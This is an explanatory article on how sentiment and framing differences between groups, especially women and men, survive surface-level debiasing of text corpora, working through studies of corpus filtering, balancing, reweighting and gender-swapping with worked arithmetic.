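# Sentiment and framing differences that remain in text data after surface-level debiasing

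## What sentiment and framing differences are, and what counts as surface-level debiasing

Debiasing a text corpus, such as the data used to train a language model, means changing the texts so that they treat groups of people more evenly. Most debiasing methods work on things a computer can count or look up in a list, such as how many women and men the texts mention, or which slurs and pronouns they contain. Differences in tone and presentation are harder to count and often remain.

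Two invented newspaper profiles give an idea of what such a difference looks like.

> Martin Keller is head pharmacist at the city hospital. Last year Keller cut waiting times by a third and opened a second dispensary. "We had the staff and used them badly," he says. Keller now wants the board to fund night service.

> Laura Brandt is head pharmacist at the city hospital. Last year colleagues helped Laura bring down waiting times, and the board gave her a second dispensary. Cheerful and much loved, she says she feels grateful to them all. Her team adores her.

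Each profile has 42 words, contains no insults, and reports shorter waiting times and a second dispensary. Still, a reader would probably choose Keller for a bigger job.

| | Keller | Brandt |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Neutral, with one negative word ("badly") | Warm: "cheerful", "loved", "grateful", "adores" |
| Agency | He cuts, opens and wants things | Colleagues help her and the board gives her things |
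| Voice | A direct quotation, judging the work | A paraphrase about her feelings |
| Naming | Surname after the first mention | First name, then only pronouns |

Software can detect much of this. In *Fair Play in the Newsroom*, Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025) estimate agency from grammatical subjects and objects, voice from direct and indirect quotation, and how far a text presents someone as an individual from the ratio of names to pronouns. These measures are rough, since Brandt is the grammatical subject of "she feels grateful" even though she does nothing in it. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026), a study of student essays, instead sorts whole sentences into "agentic" ones, about goals, independence and achievement, and "communal" ones, about warmth and relationships.

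### The basic terms

An actor is a person mentioned in a text, together with all the names, titles and pronouns that refer to them. In *Detecting Gender Discrimination on Actor Level Using Linguistic Discourse Analysis*, Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2024) distinguish how a text refers to an actor (nomination) from the characteristics it ascribes to them (predication). "Her team adores her" counts as text about Brandt only once "her" has been linked to Brandt. Automatic linking can also leave people out of an analysis. For *taz2024full* (2025), a German newspaper corpus, Urchs, Thurner and colleagues inferred gender from pronouns and analysed only actors whom their software could link to a pronoun, which excluded anyone an article names once and never calls "he" or "she".

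Sentiment is positive or negative tone. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026), which reviews 227 papers to sort out overlapping concepts, describes it as an affective response labelled positive, neutral or negative. Sentiment can be directed at a particular target, and that is the kind that matters here. "Thieves attacked the much-loved pharmacist" describes a grim event but expresses a warm attitude to the pharmacist. A sentiment gap is the difference between two groups in the average tone of the text about them.

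Framing is how a text presents a person through selection and wording, such as who acts, whom the writer quotes and which traits the writer mentions. The usual reference is a 1993 definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman, which *Semantic-based Unsupervised Framing Analysis (SUFA)* (2025) reproduces. For Entman, a writer frames something by selecting parts of what happened and making them prominent, which steers the reader towards a particular view of the problem, its causes or its remedy. Some work on Wikipedia reserves "framing bias" for loaded words, such as "pilfered from" where "based on" would do. That is too narrow here, since Brandt's profile contains no loaded word of that kind. Daffara and colleagues give an example closer to the sense needed here, in which a report calls the victim of a femicide "dead" rather than "murdered". Both words are bleak, but "dead" can hide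 the fact that somebody killed her.

*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni et al., 2025) adopts the international standards body ISO's definition of bias, which is essentially systematic differences in how people or groups are treated relative to others. Residual bias is then such a difference that remains after an intervention meant to remove bias. Whether a given difference is unfair is a separate question, since Brandt's colleagues may really have done most of the work.

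### Warm text can still belittle

A simple sentiment score would put Brandt's profile well above Keller's. Someone who checked only sentiment would conclude that the newspaper favours women.

In psychology, the theory of ambivalent sexism, which Glick and Fiske proposed in 1996, distinguishes hostile sexism, which is openly negative, from benevolent sexism, which flatters women while casting them as fragile and in need of protection. Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, point out that even a compliment like "attractive" can be harmful if it displaces words like "professional". Beyond gender, Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, describe language that belittles vulnerable groups through pity, often without the writer noticing.

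Benevolent sexism also appears in speeches that support women's suffrage and representation. In *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament*, Khursheed, Sawkar and KhudaBukhsh (2026) used a language model to label 6,531 parliamentary speeches on these topics. The model found sexist content in 54% of speeches against the cause and 21% of speeches for it, and the sexism in the supportive speeches was overwhelmingly benevolent. These figures are probably underestimates, because the model missed about half of the cases that human annotators had marked in a validation sample. An ordinary sentiment classifier run on the 886 sexist speeches rated 87% of the hostile ones and 77% of the benevolent ones negative, so it was little use for telling them apart. One likely reason is that the classifier scored whole speeches, and a speech can be benevolent about women but negative about other subjects.

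Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 case notes on older people in London, made a male and a female version of each, and had several language models summarise both. Google's Gemma, a 2024 model, wrote slightly more positive summaries for women. The gap was 0.042 on one sentiment classifier's scale from 0 to 1, and 0.007 on another's. These small gaps don't capture how the wording differed. Where a man was "a disabled individual", the matching woman was "a wheelchair user". A man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19 became "subsequent health complications" in the woman's summary. Councils allocate care by need, so a woman described more positively could receive less help. Meta's Llama 3, also from 2024, showed no gender differences on any of Rickman's measures, so the problem is avoidable.

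Tone can also be practically equal while framing is not. Marjanovic, Stańczak and Augenstein (2021), in *Quantifying gender biases towards politicians on Reddit*, collected about 10 million comments. On a word-based measure of positivity, comments about male politicians averaged 0.325 and comments about female politicians 0.314, a difference of a twentieth of a standard deviation. Naming was another matter:

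| How commenters named the politician | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Surname | 70% | 22% |
| Full name | 17% | 41% |
| Given name | 2% | 25% |

These Reddit figures need some care because Donald Trump alone appears in 3.2 million comments, against roughly 12 million mentions of men in total, so how people refer to him strongly affects the results. The software that matched comments to politicians also identified the right woman in only half of a set of test cases. *Quotegraph* (2025), which draws on millions of quotations in the news, controlled for occupation, nationality, age, prominence and features of the name itself, and found that speakers were still about twice as likely to use a woman's first name as a man's. This gap is much smaller than the raw Reddit ratio, though it comes from a different kind of text, and it would not show up in any sentiment score.

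### Four families of intervention

Balancing is meant to reduce representation bias, the unequal frequency of groups in a corpus. A curator repeats texts about an under-represented group, or drops texts about an over-represented one, until the counts roughly match.

In filtering, a word list or a classifier flags text, typically for slurs, abuse or explicit stereotypes, and the curator deletes the flagged sentence or the whole document.

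Swapping and deletion act on the words that mark group membership. In counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), the curator adds a copy of each sentence with those words swapped, such as "he" for "she". In deletion, the curator removes them. *Representation Bias in Data* (2022), a survey, cites work in which removing explicit indicators of gender, race or socioeconomic status helped a little but left a significant gap.

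In rewriting, an editor or a model replaces a slanted phrase with a neutral one and tries to keep the facts. *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text* (2019) built a training set for this from Wikipedia editors' revisions, and its main experiments used revisions where the editor had changed or removed a single word.

A surface-level intervention acts on features that can be counted or listed, such as group mentions, slurs, pronouns or flagged sentences. Balancing, swapping and the usual form of filtering are all surface-level. Rewriting is surface-level when it only replaces words from a list, but not when it changes who does what in a sentence.

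The methods do little for the two pharmacists' profiles. The genders are already balanced, with one man and one woman, and a filter would find nothing to flag. CDA would add a profile of a man whose colleagues help him and whose team adores him, and one of a woman who cuts waiting times. This evens out the association between gender and framing if the word list includes first names as well as pronouns, but it leaves Brandt's own profile unchanged. A rewriter could change "adores" to "respects", but it could not add a direct quotation from Brandt because nobody wrote down what she said.

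### Bias in a sentence and bias in a corpus

The sentence "Her team adores her" is unobjectionable on its own. It is evidence of a sentiment or framing difference only if a newspaper prints sentences like it about hundreds of women and hardly any men.

Görge and colleagues classify biases by where they have to be measured. Hate speech, derogatory language and explicit stereotypes are instance-level because a single sentence is enough to show them. Representation bias and implicit stereotypes are dataset-level because they consist of how often groups appear and which words tend to occur near them. Framing can be either. A reader who knows the event can see in one sentence that "dead" has replaced "murdered", but a habit of paraphrasing women and quoting men shows up only across many sentences.

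Sobhy (2026), in *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection*, tried to measure wording and selection separately in 902,111 French headlines. Writing "Les migrants envahissent" (migrants are invading) instead of "arrivent" (are arriving) is framing by wording, which can be seen in a single headline. An outlet that fills four in five headlines with crime stories about identifiable groups is framing by selection, even if it words every headline soberly. Sentiment scores cannot distinguish sober wording on a crime-heavy agenda from charged wording on a broader one. Across the 25 outlets, those with unusual wording also tended to have unusual selection, but the relationship left nearly half of the variation unexplained. An audit of wording alone would therefore misjudge some outlets. Headlines are also a limited test because they leave out most of an article's portrayal of a person.

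Sentence-by-sentence cleaning misses corpus-level differences because a rate is not a property of any single sentence. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 statements by men and 10,000 by women, and quotes 7,000 of the men's statements directly but only 5,000 of the women's. A filter that checks each statement separately would accept all 20,000, because there is nothing wrong with an indirect quotation. To raise the women's rate to 70% by deletion, a curator would have to remove about 2,860 of their 5,000 paraphrased statements. The curator would have no principle for choosing which ones to remove, and the corpus would end up with fewer statements by women.

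Asking people to judge the sentences does not solve this problem. Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Implicit Gender Bias*, argue that such bias is often implicit, which makes human labels unreliable, and that findings about a whole corpus are hard to interpret over short stretches of text. Their example is the reply "UR hot!", which answers a post that asks "Do I look ok?" but is an unprompted remark about someone's body under a post that reads "I love tennis!" A rule that considers only the reply's words cannot distinguish these cases.

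### Who runs into the problem

People who build training data meet this problem first. The EU's AI Act requires them to identify and mitigate bias against protected groups, but Görge and colleagues complain that practical guidance on how to do so for text is lacking. Researchers who use corpora as evidence risk relying on text that has already been partly cleaned. A historian studying sexism in parliamentary speeches may want it left in, but has to know whether an earlier clean-up removed the crude remarks and left the courteously sexist ones. Auditors have to judge other people's claims, and Sobhy notes that the EU's Digital Services Act now requires independent audits at the scale of whole platforms. An auditor cannot tell from a sentiment score alone whether a difference comes from the wording of the texts or from the choice of what to publish.

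## Balancing and filtering documents: what changes and what stays

Suppose a corpus mentions men 2,000 times and women 1,000 times. On a sentiment scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive), the text about the men averages +0.10 and the text about the women −0.05, a gap of 0.15. A curator balances the counts by dropping half of the mentions of men at random. The remaining 1,000 should still average about +0.10, because a random half of a group resembles the whole, so the expected gap is still 0.15.

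Balancing could close this gap only if the dropped mentions were unusually warm, averaging +0.25, so that the remaining 1,000 averaged −0.05. A curator who balances only the number of mentions has no reason to choose them that way. Duplicating texts about women doesn't help either, because the copies have the same average as the originals.

Filtering out abuse works a little better. Suppose the original corpus contains 50 abusive mentions of women and 40 of men, each with a score of −0.9, and the curator deletes them all.

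| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | −0.050 (1,000 mentions) | +0.100 (2,000 mentions) | 0.150 |
| After dropping half the men at random | −0.050 (1,000) | +0.100 (1,000) | 0.150 |
| After deleting the abuse instead | −0.005 (950) | +0.120 (1,960) | 0.126 |

Abuse made up 5% of the mentions of women and 2% of the mentions of men, so deleting it raises the women's average more. Still, deleting all of it removes only about a sixth of the gap. In general, if a group averages *m*, and the curator deletes a fraction *p* of its mentions that averages *a*, the new average is (*m* − *pa*)/(1 − *p*). For small *p*, the shift is roughly *p* × (*m* − *a*). Abuse is extreme, so *m* − *a* is large, but it is also rare, so *p* is small. The men's average rises too, which cancels part of the improvement. To raise the women's average to +0.10 this way without changing the men's,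 the curator would have to delete 150 mentions of women at −0.9, three times as many as there are.

Whether balancing changes a framing measure depends on how an analyst builds the measure. Suppose the newspaper quotes someone directly in one mention out of five, for women and men alike. That makes 400 quotations of men and 200 of women, so women have a third of all quotations. After the curator drops half the men, women have half. The share changes because it depends on how many men and women are in the data, while the quotation rate within each group is still one in five.

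### Filtering 1.8 million newspaper articles

Urchs and colleagues applied both kinds of removal to *taz2024full*, which contains about 1.83 million articles published between 1980 and 2024 in the left-leaning Berlin daily *taz*. When they first described the corpus, they found that men dominated the coverage and that text about women was slightly more negative throughout the period. In 2023, the average sentiment score was −0.03 for women and −0.02 for men.

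The pipeline groups names that share a part, so that "Angela Merkel" and "Merkel" count as one actor, and collects every sentence that contains the actor's name or a linked pronoun. From these sentences it computes four measures for the women and the men in each article. One is average sentiment, which a ready-made German classifier scores from −1 to +1. The other three, introduced earlier, are the ratios of subjects to objects (agency), direct to indirect quotations (voice), and names to pronouns (naming).

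Before dividing, the pipeline adds 1 to each count, so the ratio for agency is (subjects + 1)/(objects + 1). This smoothing avoids division by zero and makes the ratios from very small counts less extreme.

An article gets a flag for sentiment if the averages for women and men differ by more than 0.3, and a flag for each of the other measures if the two ratios differ by more than 0.5. Urchs and colleagues set the sentiment threshold lower because sentiment scores cluster near zero. By default, two of the four possible flags are enough to exclude an article, but users can change the thresholds and the number of flags required.

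A separate step then balances the corpus as a whole. It removes articles according to how much each one adds to the overall imbalance, and stops when the ratio of women to men is between 0.75 and 1.25 for both actors and mentions. This is a loose definition of balance, since a ratio of 0.75 still means 57 men for every 43 women.

Some of the error in these measures comes from the software. *Detecting Gender Discrimination in Natural Language Processing* (Urchs, 2025), the dissertation behind this work, reports that the pipeline links German pronouns poorly and can merge two people who share a name. Processing choices may have a large effect on the results. In the original corpus paper, women receive 45% of all mentions in 2023, but in the filtering paper, which used an extended pipeline, they receive 39% for the same year. Both figures cover the same newspaper, so the difference presumably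 comes from the processing.

### How many articles went

In the first version of their paper, from August 2025, Urchs and colleagues reported that the flags excluded 279,772 articles and balancing removed another 17,815, for a total of 16% of the corpus. In the revised version, they reported that the flags excluded 20 articles and balancing removed 17,816, for a total of about 1%.

The revised numbers are slightly inconsistent. The two steps sum to 17,836, but the paper also gives a total of 17,796 (17,212 + 564 + 20). This second total is 40 lower than the first and 20 lower than the 17,816 given for balancing alone. The same 20 articles were probably counted more than once, which makes no practical difference.

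The fall from 279,772 to 20 is hard to reconcile with the rule as written. A short article might mention one man and no women, with the man as the subject of one sentence and quoted directly once. His agency and quotation ratios are then both (1 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 2, while both ratios for women are (0 + 1)/(0 + 1) = 1. Both differences exceed 0.5, so the article gets two flags and should be removed. *taz* must have printed a great many articles like this in four decades, which makes a count of 279,772 believable.

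### What shrank and what stayed

The first version reports that, after filtering and balancing, women and men were nearly equal in numbers of actors and mentions. Women's share of direct quotations rose, and the gap between men and women in subject roles fell from about 30 percentage points to about 5. Text about women, however, remained slightly more negative. Urchs and colleagues suggest that evaluative language is harder to correct than representation by restructuring a corpus, possibly because it comes from word associations or the conventions of journalism.

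There is a simpler explanation, which is that the measures that improved are mostly shares across groups. The dissertation presents "subject roles (% of known roles)" as a normalised measure of agency, but the number in the yearly reports is women's share of everybody's subject roles. The report for 2023 in the filtering paper contains enough raw counts to work out the rates within each group as well:

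| *taz*, 2023 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all mentions | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| Share of all subject roles | 38.1% | 61.9% |
| Share of all direct quotations | 38.0% | 62.0% |
| Subjects, as a share of the group's own subject and object roles | 94.3% | 95.2% |
| Direct quotations, as a share of the group's own quotations | 72.0% | 71.5% |

Women had 38% of the subject roles because they had 39% of the mentions. When the pipeline found women in a subject or object role, they were subjects at almost the same rate as men, and when *taz* quoted women, it did so directly just as often as with men. A 30-point gap in subject roles therefore almost certainly reflects how often each group is mentioned, and balancing the mentions shrinks it automatically, as with the 400 and 200 quotations above. Average sentiment is a rate within each group, so balancing doesn't affect it. The contrast between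 "structure", which improved, and tone, which didn't, may therefore reflect how the analysts defined the measures more than how deep each kind of bias is. The role and quotation figures cover only 2023. In earlier decades *taz* may well have paraphrased women more often, and the yearly shares wouldn't show it.

The evidence that the sentiment gap survived filtering is also weaker than it looks. The first version plots average sentiment after filtering, but the only figure it gives is that the gap stays below 0.3, which is the threshold for a single article. The gap across the whole corpus was already far below that before filtering. It was about 0.01 in the original report for 2023, and in the filtering paper's own report for that year both groups average −0.01. The revised version gives no sentiment result for the filtered corpus, though Urchs and colleagues still conclude in the published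 abstract that subtler biases in sentiment and framing remain. They are probably right, since the arithmetic predicts it, but the paper doesn't show whether the gap shrank, stayed the same or grew.

### What the flags pick up

The flags have several problems of design, and anyone who wants to reuse the pipeline should know about them.

An article with five male subjects, one male object and no women gets a ratio of (5 + 1)/(1 + 1) = 3 for men and, solely because of the smoothing, 1 for women. It is then flagged for unequal agency even though it contains no women to compare with the men. The absence of women may be a problem of representation, but the balancing step already deals with that. Requiring a minimum number of mentions for both groups would prevent this confusion.

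Subtracting one ratio from another gives inconsistent results even when both groups are present. If men have a ratio of 3 and women a ratio of 2, the difference is 1 and the article is flagged. If men have 1/2 and women 1/3, the difference is 0.17 and the article isn't flagged, although the men's ratio is one and a half times the women's in both cases. Urchs and colleagues describe the 0.5 threshold as marking cases where one gender is at least twice as prominent, but it flags ratios of 10 and 9 and misses 0.4 and 0.1, where one is four times the other. Subtracting the logarithms of the ratios instead would give the same difference for any two pairs in the same proportion.

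This matters in practice because subjects far outnumber objects in the corpus, by about 18 to 1 in 2023. If a man is the subject of three sentences in an article and a woman the subject of two, and neither is ever an object, their ratios are 4 and 3. The article is then flagged for unequal agency, even though both act whenever they appear.

Comparing sentiment within each article also misses most of a corpus-wide gap. Urchs and colleagues found that many articles mention only men or only women. If the articles about women average −0.2 in sentiment and the articles about men average +0.1, the corpus has a gap of 0.3 that a comparison within articles can't detect. When an article does mention both, the sentiment flag doesn't depend on which gender is described more warmly. An article that describes women much more warmly than men is as likely to be removed as one that does the reverse, and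 removing some of each leaves the average difference roughly unchanged.

### How far removing 1% of articles could change the tone

In the revised version, every article the balancing step removed mentions only men. The average for women therefore can't have changed, except possibly through the 20 flagged articles. The average for men can have changed only if the removed articles differ in tone from the rest.

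Suppose every article counts equally toward the men's average, and the removed articles make up 1% of the total. If they all had the highest possible score of +1, removing them would lower the average by about 0.01. That would be just enough to close the gap reported for 2023, but it would require about 17,800 newspaper articles of pure praise. If the removed articles averaged +0.1, which is still fairly positive for this newspaper, the men's average would fall by about 0.001.

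An average over mentions can shift more, because 1% of articles can hold much more than 1% of the mentions. In 2023 there were 0.64 mentions of women for every mention of a man. To reach 0.75 by removing only text about men, a curator would have to remove about 15% of the mentions of men, presumably by picking long articles. If the text in those articles were 0.05 warmer than the average for men, removing it would lower that average by about 0.009 and close nearly the whole gap. If it were 0.05 colder, removing it would almost double the gap.

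Balancing could have noticeably changed the sentiment gap in either direction, but only by accident, because the procedure chose articles by their number of men and not by their tone. Even if the gap had closed, the reason would have been that the corpus lost some long, cheerful articles about men, and every sentence about a woman would still read as it did before. The gap may also come from subject matter, for instance if *taz* writes about women more often as victims of violence. Only a comparison of how women and men are written about within the same subjects could settle that.

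### Reweighting instead of deleting

Instead of discarding text, a curator can keep every document and weight some more heavily than others in training. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023) tested this on a large scale in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*. The models are now old, but the result about the data doesn't depend on them.

Serrano and colleagues used labelled datasets in which no single word should predict the right answer. They weren't studying groups of people. In one dataset, SNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The word "nobody" occurs in 2,381 of its training examples, and 2,368 of those are labelled "contradiction". A model can learn to link the word to the label without understanding the sentences.

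To remove such shortcuts, they weighted every training example so that each word would occur, as nearly as possible, equally often with each label. They balanced thousands of words at once (3,866 in SNLI). They then checked 200 randomly chosen word pairs, which the procedure had not tried to balance. The figures below are average distances from an even spread of labels, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Single words, before | Single words, after | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after |
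|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 | 0.040 | 0.059 | 0.122 |
| QNLI | 0.042 | 0.012 | 0.134 | 0.173 |
| QQP | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.215 | 0.224 |

In all three datasets, single words improved but word pairs got worse. In a fourth dataset, MNLI, single words also got worse, from 0.022 to 0.084. They had been close to even at the start, so there was little room for improvement.

An invented example, with groups in place of labels, shows how this can happen. The word "cheerful" occurs in 30 texts about women and 10 about men, while the phrase "cheerful colleague" is already balanced, with 5 texts about each. The curator triples the weight of the 10 texts about men. This balances "cheerful" at 30 to 30 but skews "cheerful colleague" to 5 to 15. More careful weights could avoid this case, but every phrase the curator adds is another condition that the same weights have to satisfy. Serrano and colleagues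 conclude that reducing bias at several levels of detail at once is probably not feasible for natural language.

They also trained models on the reweighted data. To test for bias, they compared a model's accuracy on examples where a word appears with its usual label and examples where it appears with an unusual one. There was very strong statistical evidence that pretrained models fine-tuned on SNLI and QQP still did better on the usual labels. On QNLI, the evidence was mixed before reweighting and absent afterwards. Small networks without pretraining showed the bias on all three datasets, so pretraining can't explain all of it. The bias may remain because of the word pairs, or because the unusual examples are still few and similar to each other, however much weight each one carries.

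This is a warning for anyone who balances a corpus on a list of words, but it doesn't prove that the same thing happens to framing. The texts in these datasets are very short, and Serrano and colleagues doubt that the results carry over directly to longer ones. Framing does depend on how words are combined, however. "Helped" is neutral by itself, but "helped her" and "she helped" put a woman in opposite roles. A word list that treats "helped" as one item will miss the difference.

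### Whose text the filters remove

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (June 2026), Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues audited four filters that developers run on web text before training a language model, to see which mentions of people the filters flag. They took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found the sentences that mention people by gender or region of origin. Two of the filters are word lists, Hatebase for slurs and Shutterstock for sexual vocabulary. The other two are classifiers: the toxicity filter from the training corpus Dolma, and HateBERT, a language model further trained on posts from communities that Reddit had banned for abuse.

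| Sentences flagged (%) | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatebase | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Shutterstock | 47.3 | 61.4 | 48.5 | 76.8 |
| Dolma | 23.5 | 25.5 | 23.0 | 20.5 |
| HateBERT | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Almost all of the difference between groups comes from the sexual word list, which matches a word wherever it occurs. Regions differed even more. The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of the sentences that mention Central Americans and 46.4% of those that mention Western Europeans, while the Hatebase list flagged only 0.2% of the Central American sentences. A rate near 100% on one list and near zero on the other probably reflects one kind of page, such as adult listings, rather than text on Central Americans in general.

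It isn't clear what total the percentages are based on. Stranisci and colleagues describe the set as 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. Each column should then add up to at least 100, but the column for men adds up to 77. If the percentages do refer only to flagged sentences, then 61.4% against 47.3% means that sexual vocabulary is more often the reason when a filter flags text about women, not that filters remove text about women more often.

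Two linguistics students then judged 500 of the sentences, weighing the harm of keeping each one against the harm of removing it. They would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged, including a sentence flagged by the Dolma classifier that describes scraping a bit of skin off a wart to examine it. This suggests that the filters remove a good deal of harmless text. However, the 88.5% shouldn't be used as an error rate for filters in general, because Stranisci and colleagues oversampled sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the two students agreed with each other on 85% of their decisions.

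The four filters also let through text that belittles people politely. An advertisement that describes call girls in Hyderabad as "professional, attractive" passes all four. It contains no slur and its tone is warm. One of the students would have kept it, on the grounds that removing it could leave sex workers unrepresented. MD-Judge, a model built to screen chatbot inputs and outputs, processed 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged and placed 2,948 of them, a little over 1%, in its category for representation and toxicity. This count depends on a single model's classifications, but three of the four filters also target that category.

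Stranisci and colleagues didn't measure the tone of the text that remained, so we can't tell from their audit whether such filters widen or narrow a sentiment gap. Filters can, however, upset a balance in numbers. If a corpus has 1,000 mentions each of women and men, and a filter deletes 60 mentions of women and 45 of men, 940 and 955 remain. A curator who wants equal numbers should filter first and balance afterwards.

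### African American Language in filtered corpora

A direct before-and-after comparison exists for one group, speakers of African American Language (AAL). AAL is the variety of English that many African Americans speak, and it has its own grammatical rules. For example, speakers can leave out "is", as in "he running". In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to look for AAL in 12 openly available training corpora. AAL made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which is relatively lightly filtered, but only 0.007% in the earlier RedPajama.

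The web corpus C4 exists both with and without block-list filtering. According to Stranisci and colleagues, the block list is the same sexual word list that they audited. Filtering cut C4 from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. The number of AAL documents fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%, which is nearly five times the overall rate.

Part of that loss may be text wrongly classified as AAL. Three native speakers of AAL with a background in linguistics checked a sample from C4. They found AAL features in only 45% of the texts in the best-performing band of classifier scores, and in 23% of those where the classifier was most confident. Many of the false matches were lists of search terms and rappers' names. Still, the block list isn't the only filter that removes AAL disproportionately. Deas and colleagues also ran 16 automated filters for language, toxicity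 and quality on equal numbers of texts in AAL and in White Mainstream English, the variety typical of Wikipedia, and 13 were more likely to remove the AAL texts.

Filtering also changed the kind of AAL that remains. Leaving out "is", one of the best-documented features of everyday AAL, was the most frequently detected feature before C4's makers applied the block list and was far less common afterwards. At least 12% of the remaining documents share passages with hip hop lyrics, which don't represent how people ordinarily talk.

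The block list reduced the share of texts that the annotators considered stereotyping or inappropriate for a model to produce, but they still judged 24.5% of the remaining texts to reinforce stereotypes and 28.9% to be inappropriate. These two figures are weak evidence, because the annotators hardly agreed on which texts deserved the labels. They agreed much better on whether a native speaker was likely to have written a text. They thought 51% of the remaining texts with AAL features probably weren't written by a native speaker. Most of those didn't seem to be written by a human, and the rest included posts from company accounts that imitated AAL to sell things.

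## Swapping or deleting identity words: what a classifier can still recover

Balancing or filtering a corpus changes which texts it contains but not their wording. Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds copies of texts with the identity words swapped. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018) set out the general method in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*.

The curator first needs a list of word pairs, such as he/she and actor/actress. Görge and colleagues accept a word only if it refers to the group unambiguously, carries no stereotype and isn't a personal name. GPT-4.1 proposed candidates for their gender list, and a human reviewer kept 142 of the 324 most frequent pairs. The reviewer dropped "manager" as ambiguous and "manageress" as archaic.

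A program then replaces all the listed words in one pass. If it changed every "he" to "she" first and every "she" to "he" afterwards, all of these pronouns would end up as "he".

The program must also keep the grammar correct. To change "Her team adores her", from the pharmacist's profile, to "His team adores him", it has to tell the two uses of "her" apart. Lu and colleagues use part-of-speech tags for this. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) instead uses fixed rules about the neighbouring words, so that "her" becomes "him" after a verb like "gave" and "his" in most other places. Inflected languages are harder than English because, as *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) notes, the program has to find and update every word that refers to the person. In German, all three words change when "eine beliebte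 Apothekerin" (a popular pharmacist) becomes "ein beliebter Apotheker".

The copies can join the originals (two-sided CDA) or replace them (one-sided CDA). Adding them doubles the corpus. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019) point out in *It's All in the Name* that it also gives the text odd statistics, because almost every word then occurs an even number of times. They prefer to flip a coin for each document and swap all of it or none of it. This keeps the corpus the same size and each person's gender consistent within a document.

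### Complete swapping closes the gap

The corpus from the previous section has 1,000 mentions of women averaging −0.05 in sentiment and 2,000 mentions of men averaging +0.10. If a curator adds a gender-swapped copy of every mention, women have their original 1,000 mentions plus 2,000 copied from men, and men have their original 2,000 plus 1,000 copied from women. Both groups then have 3,000 mentions averaging +0.05, so the gap in average sentiment is zero.

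This is a strong result because it also holds for anything else in the surrounding words. If the corpus had more direct quotes from men than from women, it now has equally many from each, and nobody had to measure quotation first. Balancing "cheerful" by reweighting could unbalance "cheerful colleague", but complete swapping balances both, along with every longer phrase, because it copies whole sentences.

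The argument assumes that a sentiment scorer gives a sentence and its mirror image the same score. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Gaut and colleagues, 2019), a literature review, cites work in which sentiment systems linked anger with sentences about women more often than with sentences about men. A scorer like that would produce a gap even in a perfectly mirrored corpus. A mirrored corpus is therefore a useful test of the scorer, since any gap there must be the scorer's error.

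Lu and colleagues tested the method on a model that works out which words refer to the same person. They measured how differently the model scored the link between an occupation, such as "doctor", and "he" or "she". Training on the augmented data cut the average difference by 66%, from 3.00 to 1.03, with no loss of accuracy. The remaining third is consistent with the arithmetic, because they had left gendered words unswapped when these referred to a named person, and the model used ready-made word vectors trained on unswapped text. When they debiased the vectors as well, the reduction reached 83%.

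### Names, missing words and false sentences

The exception for named people avoids errors such as turning Queen Elizabeth into King Elizabeth, but most of the important people in a newspaper are named. Hall Maudslay and colleagues give the example "Tom ... He is a successful and powerful executive". The copy added to the corpus keeps "he", so the link between "he" and "executive" occurs twice. They argue that this could strengthen the association, but the rest of the corpus doubles too, so it is safer to say that the method leaves the association in place.

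Their solution is to swap names as well. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired names that were similar in both frequency and how strongly they lean towards one gender. Matching on gender alone might pair the very common "James" with the rare "Sybil". "Sybil" would then occur almost entirely in text originally written about men and become a new marker for it. Matching on frequency alone might pair "John" with "Taylor", a name shared by many women and men.

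Swapping names made a clear difference. On one standard test of gender stereotypes in word vectors, plain CDA lowered the score from 1.32 to 0.67 for news text, but only from 1.64 to 1.58 for Wikipedia. Swapping names too, with the coin flip, brought the scores to −0.19 for news text and 1.05 for Wikipedia. Plain CDA's high Wikipedia score doesn't necessarily contradict the arithmetic above, because the score divides a difference by its spread and can stay high even when the difference has become small.

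An older alternative replaces names with codes, so that "Mary likes her mother Jan" becomes "E1 likes his father E2". *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation* (2023) argues against this because real texts contain real names, so the associations with those names persist when someone uses the model.

Any dictionary will also have gaps and ambiguous entries. In *FairFlow*, Tokpo and Calders (2024) ran the name-swapping method on a set of biographies. One woman's "Bachelor and Masters of Accountancy" became a man's "Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy". In another, Laura became Anthony, but "herself" wasn't on the list, so Anthony discovered his passion for programming "after teaching herself some Python".

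Other swaps are grammatical but false. Sun and colleagues mention "he gave birth". "She was the first woman to lead the ministry" is just as bad when swapped, and harder for software to catch. Careful designs therefore make exceptions:

- *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how language models prioritise emergency patients, excludes pregnancy and conditions such as prostate complaints from its swaps.
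- Görge and colleagues skip sentences that seem to be about history or politics.
- *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* leaves quotations alone, as well as phrases like "White House" when it swaps words for race.

These exceptions are sensible, but they all reduce coverage. They would reduce it a lot in a newspaper, because much of the text is about politics and much of what people say about each other appears in quotations.

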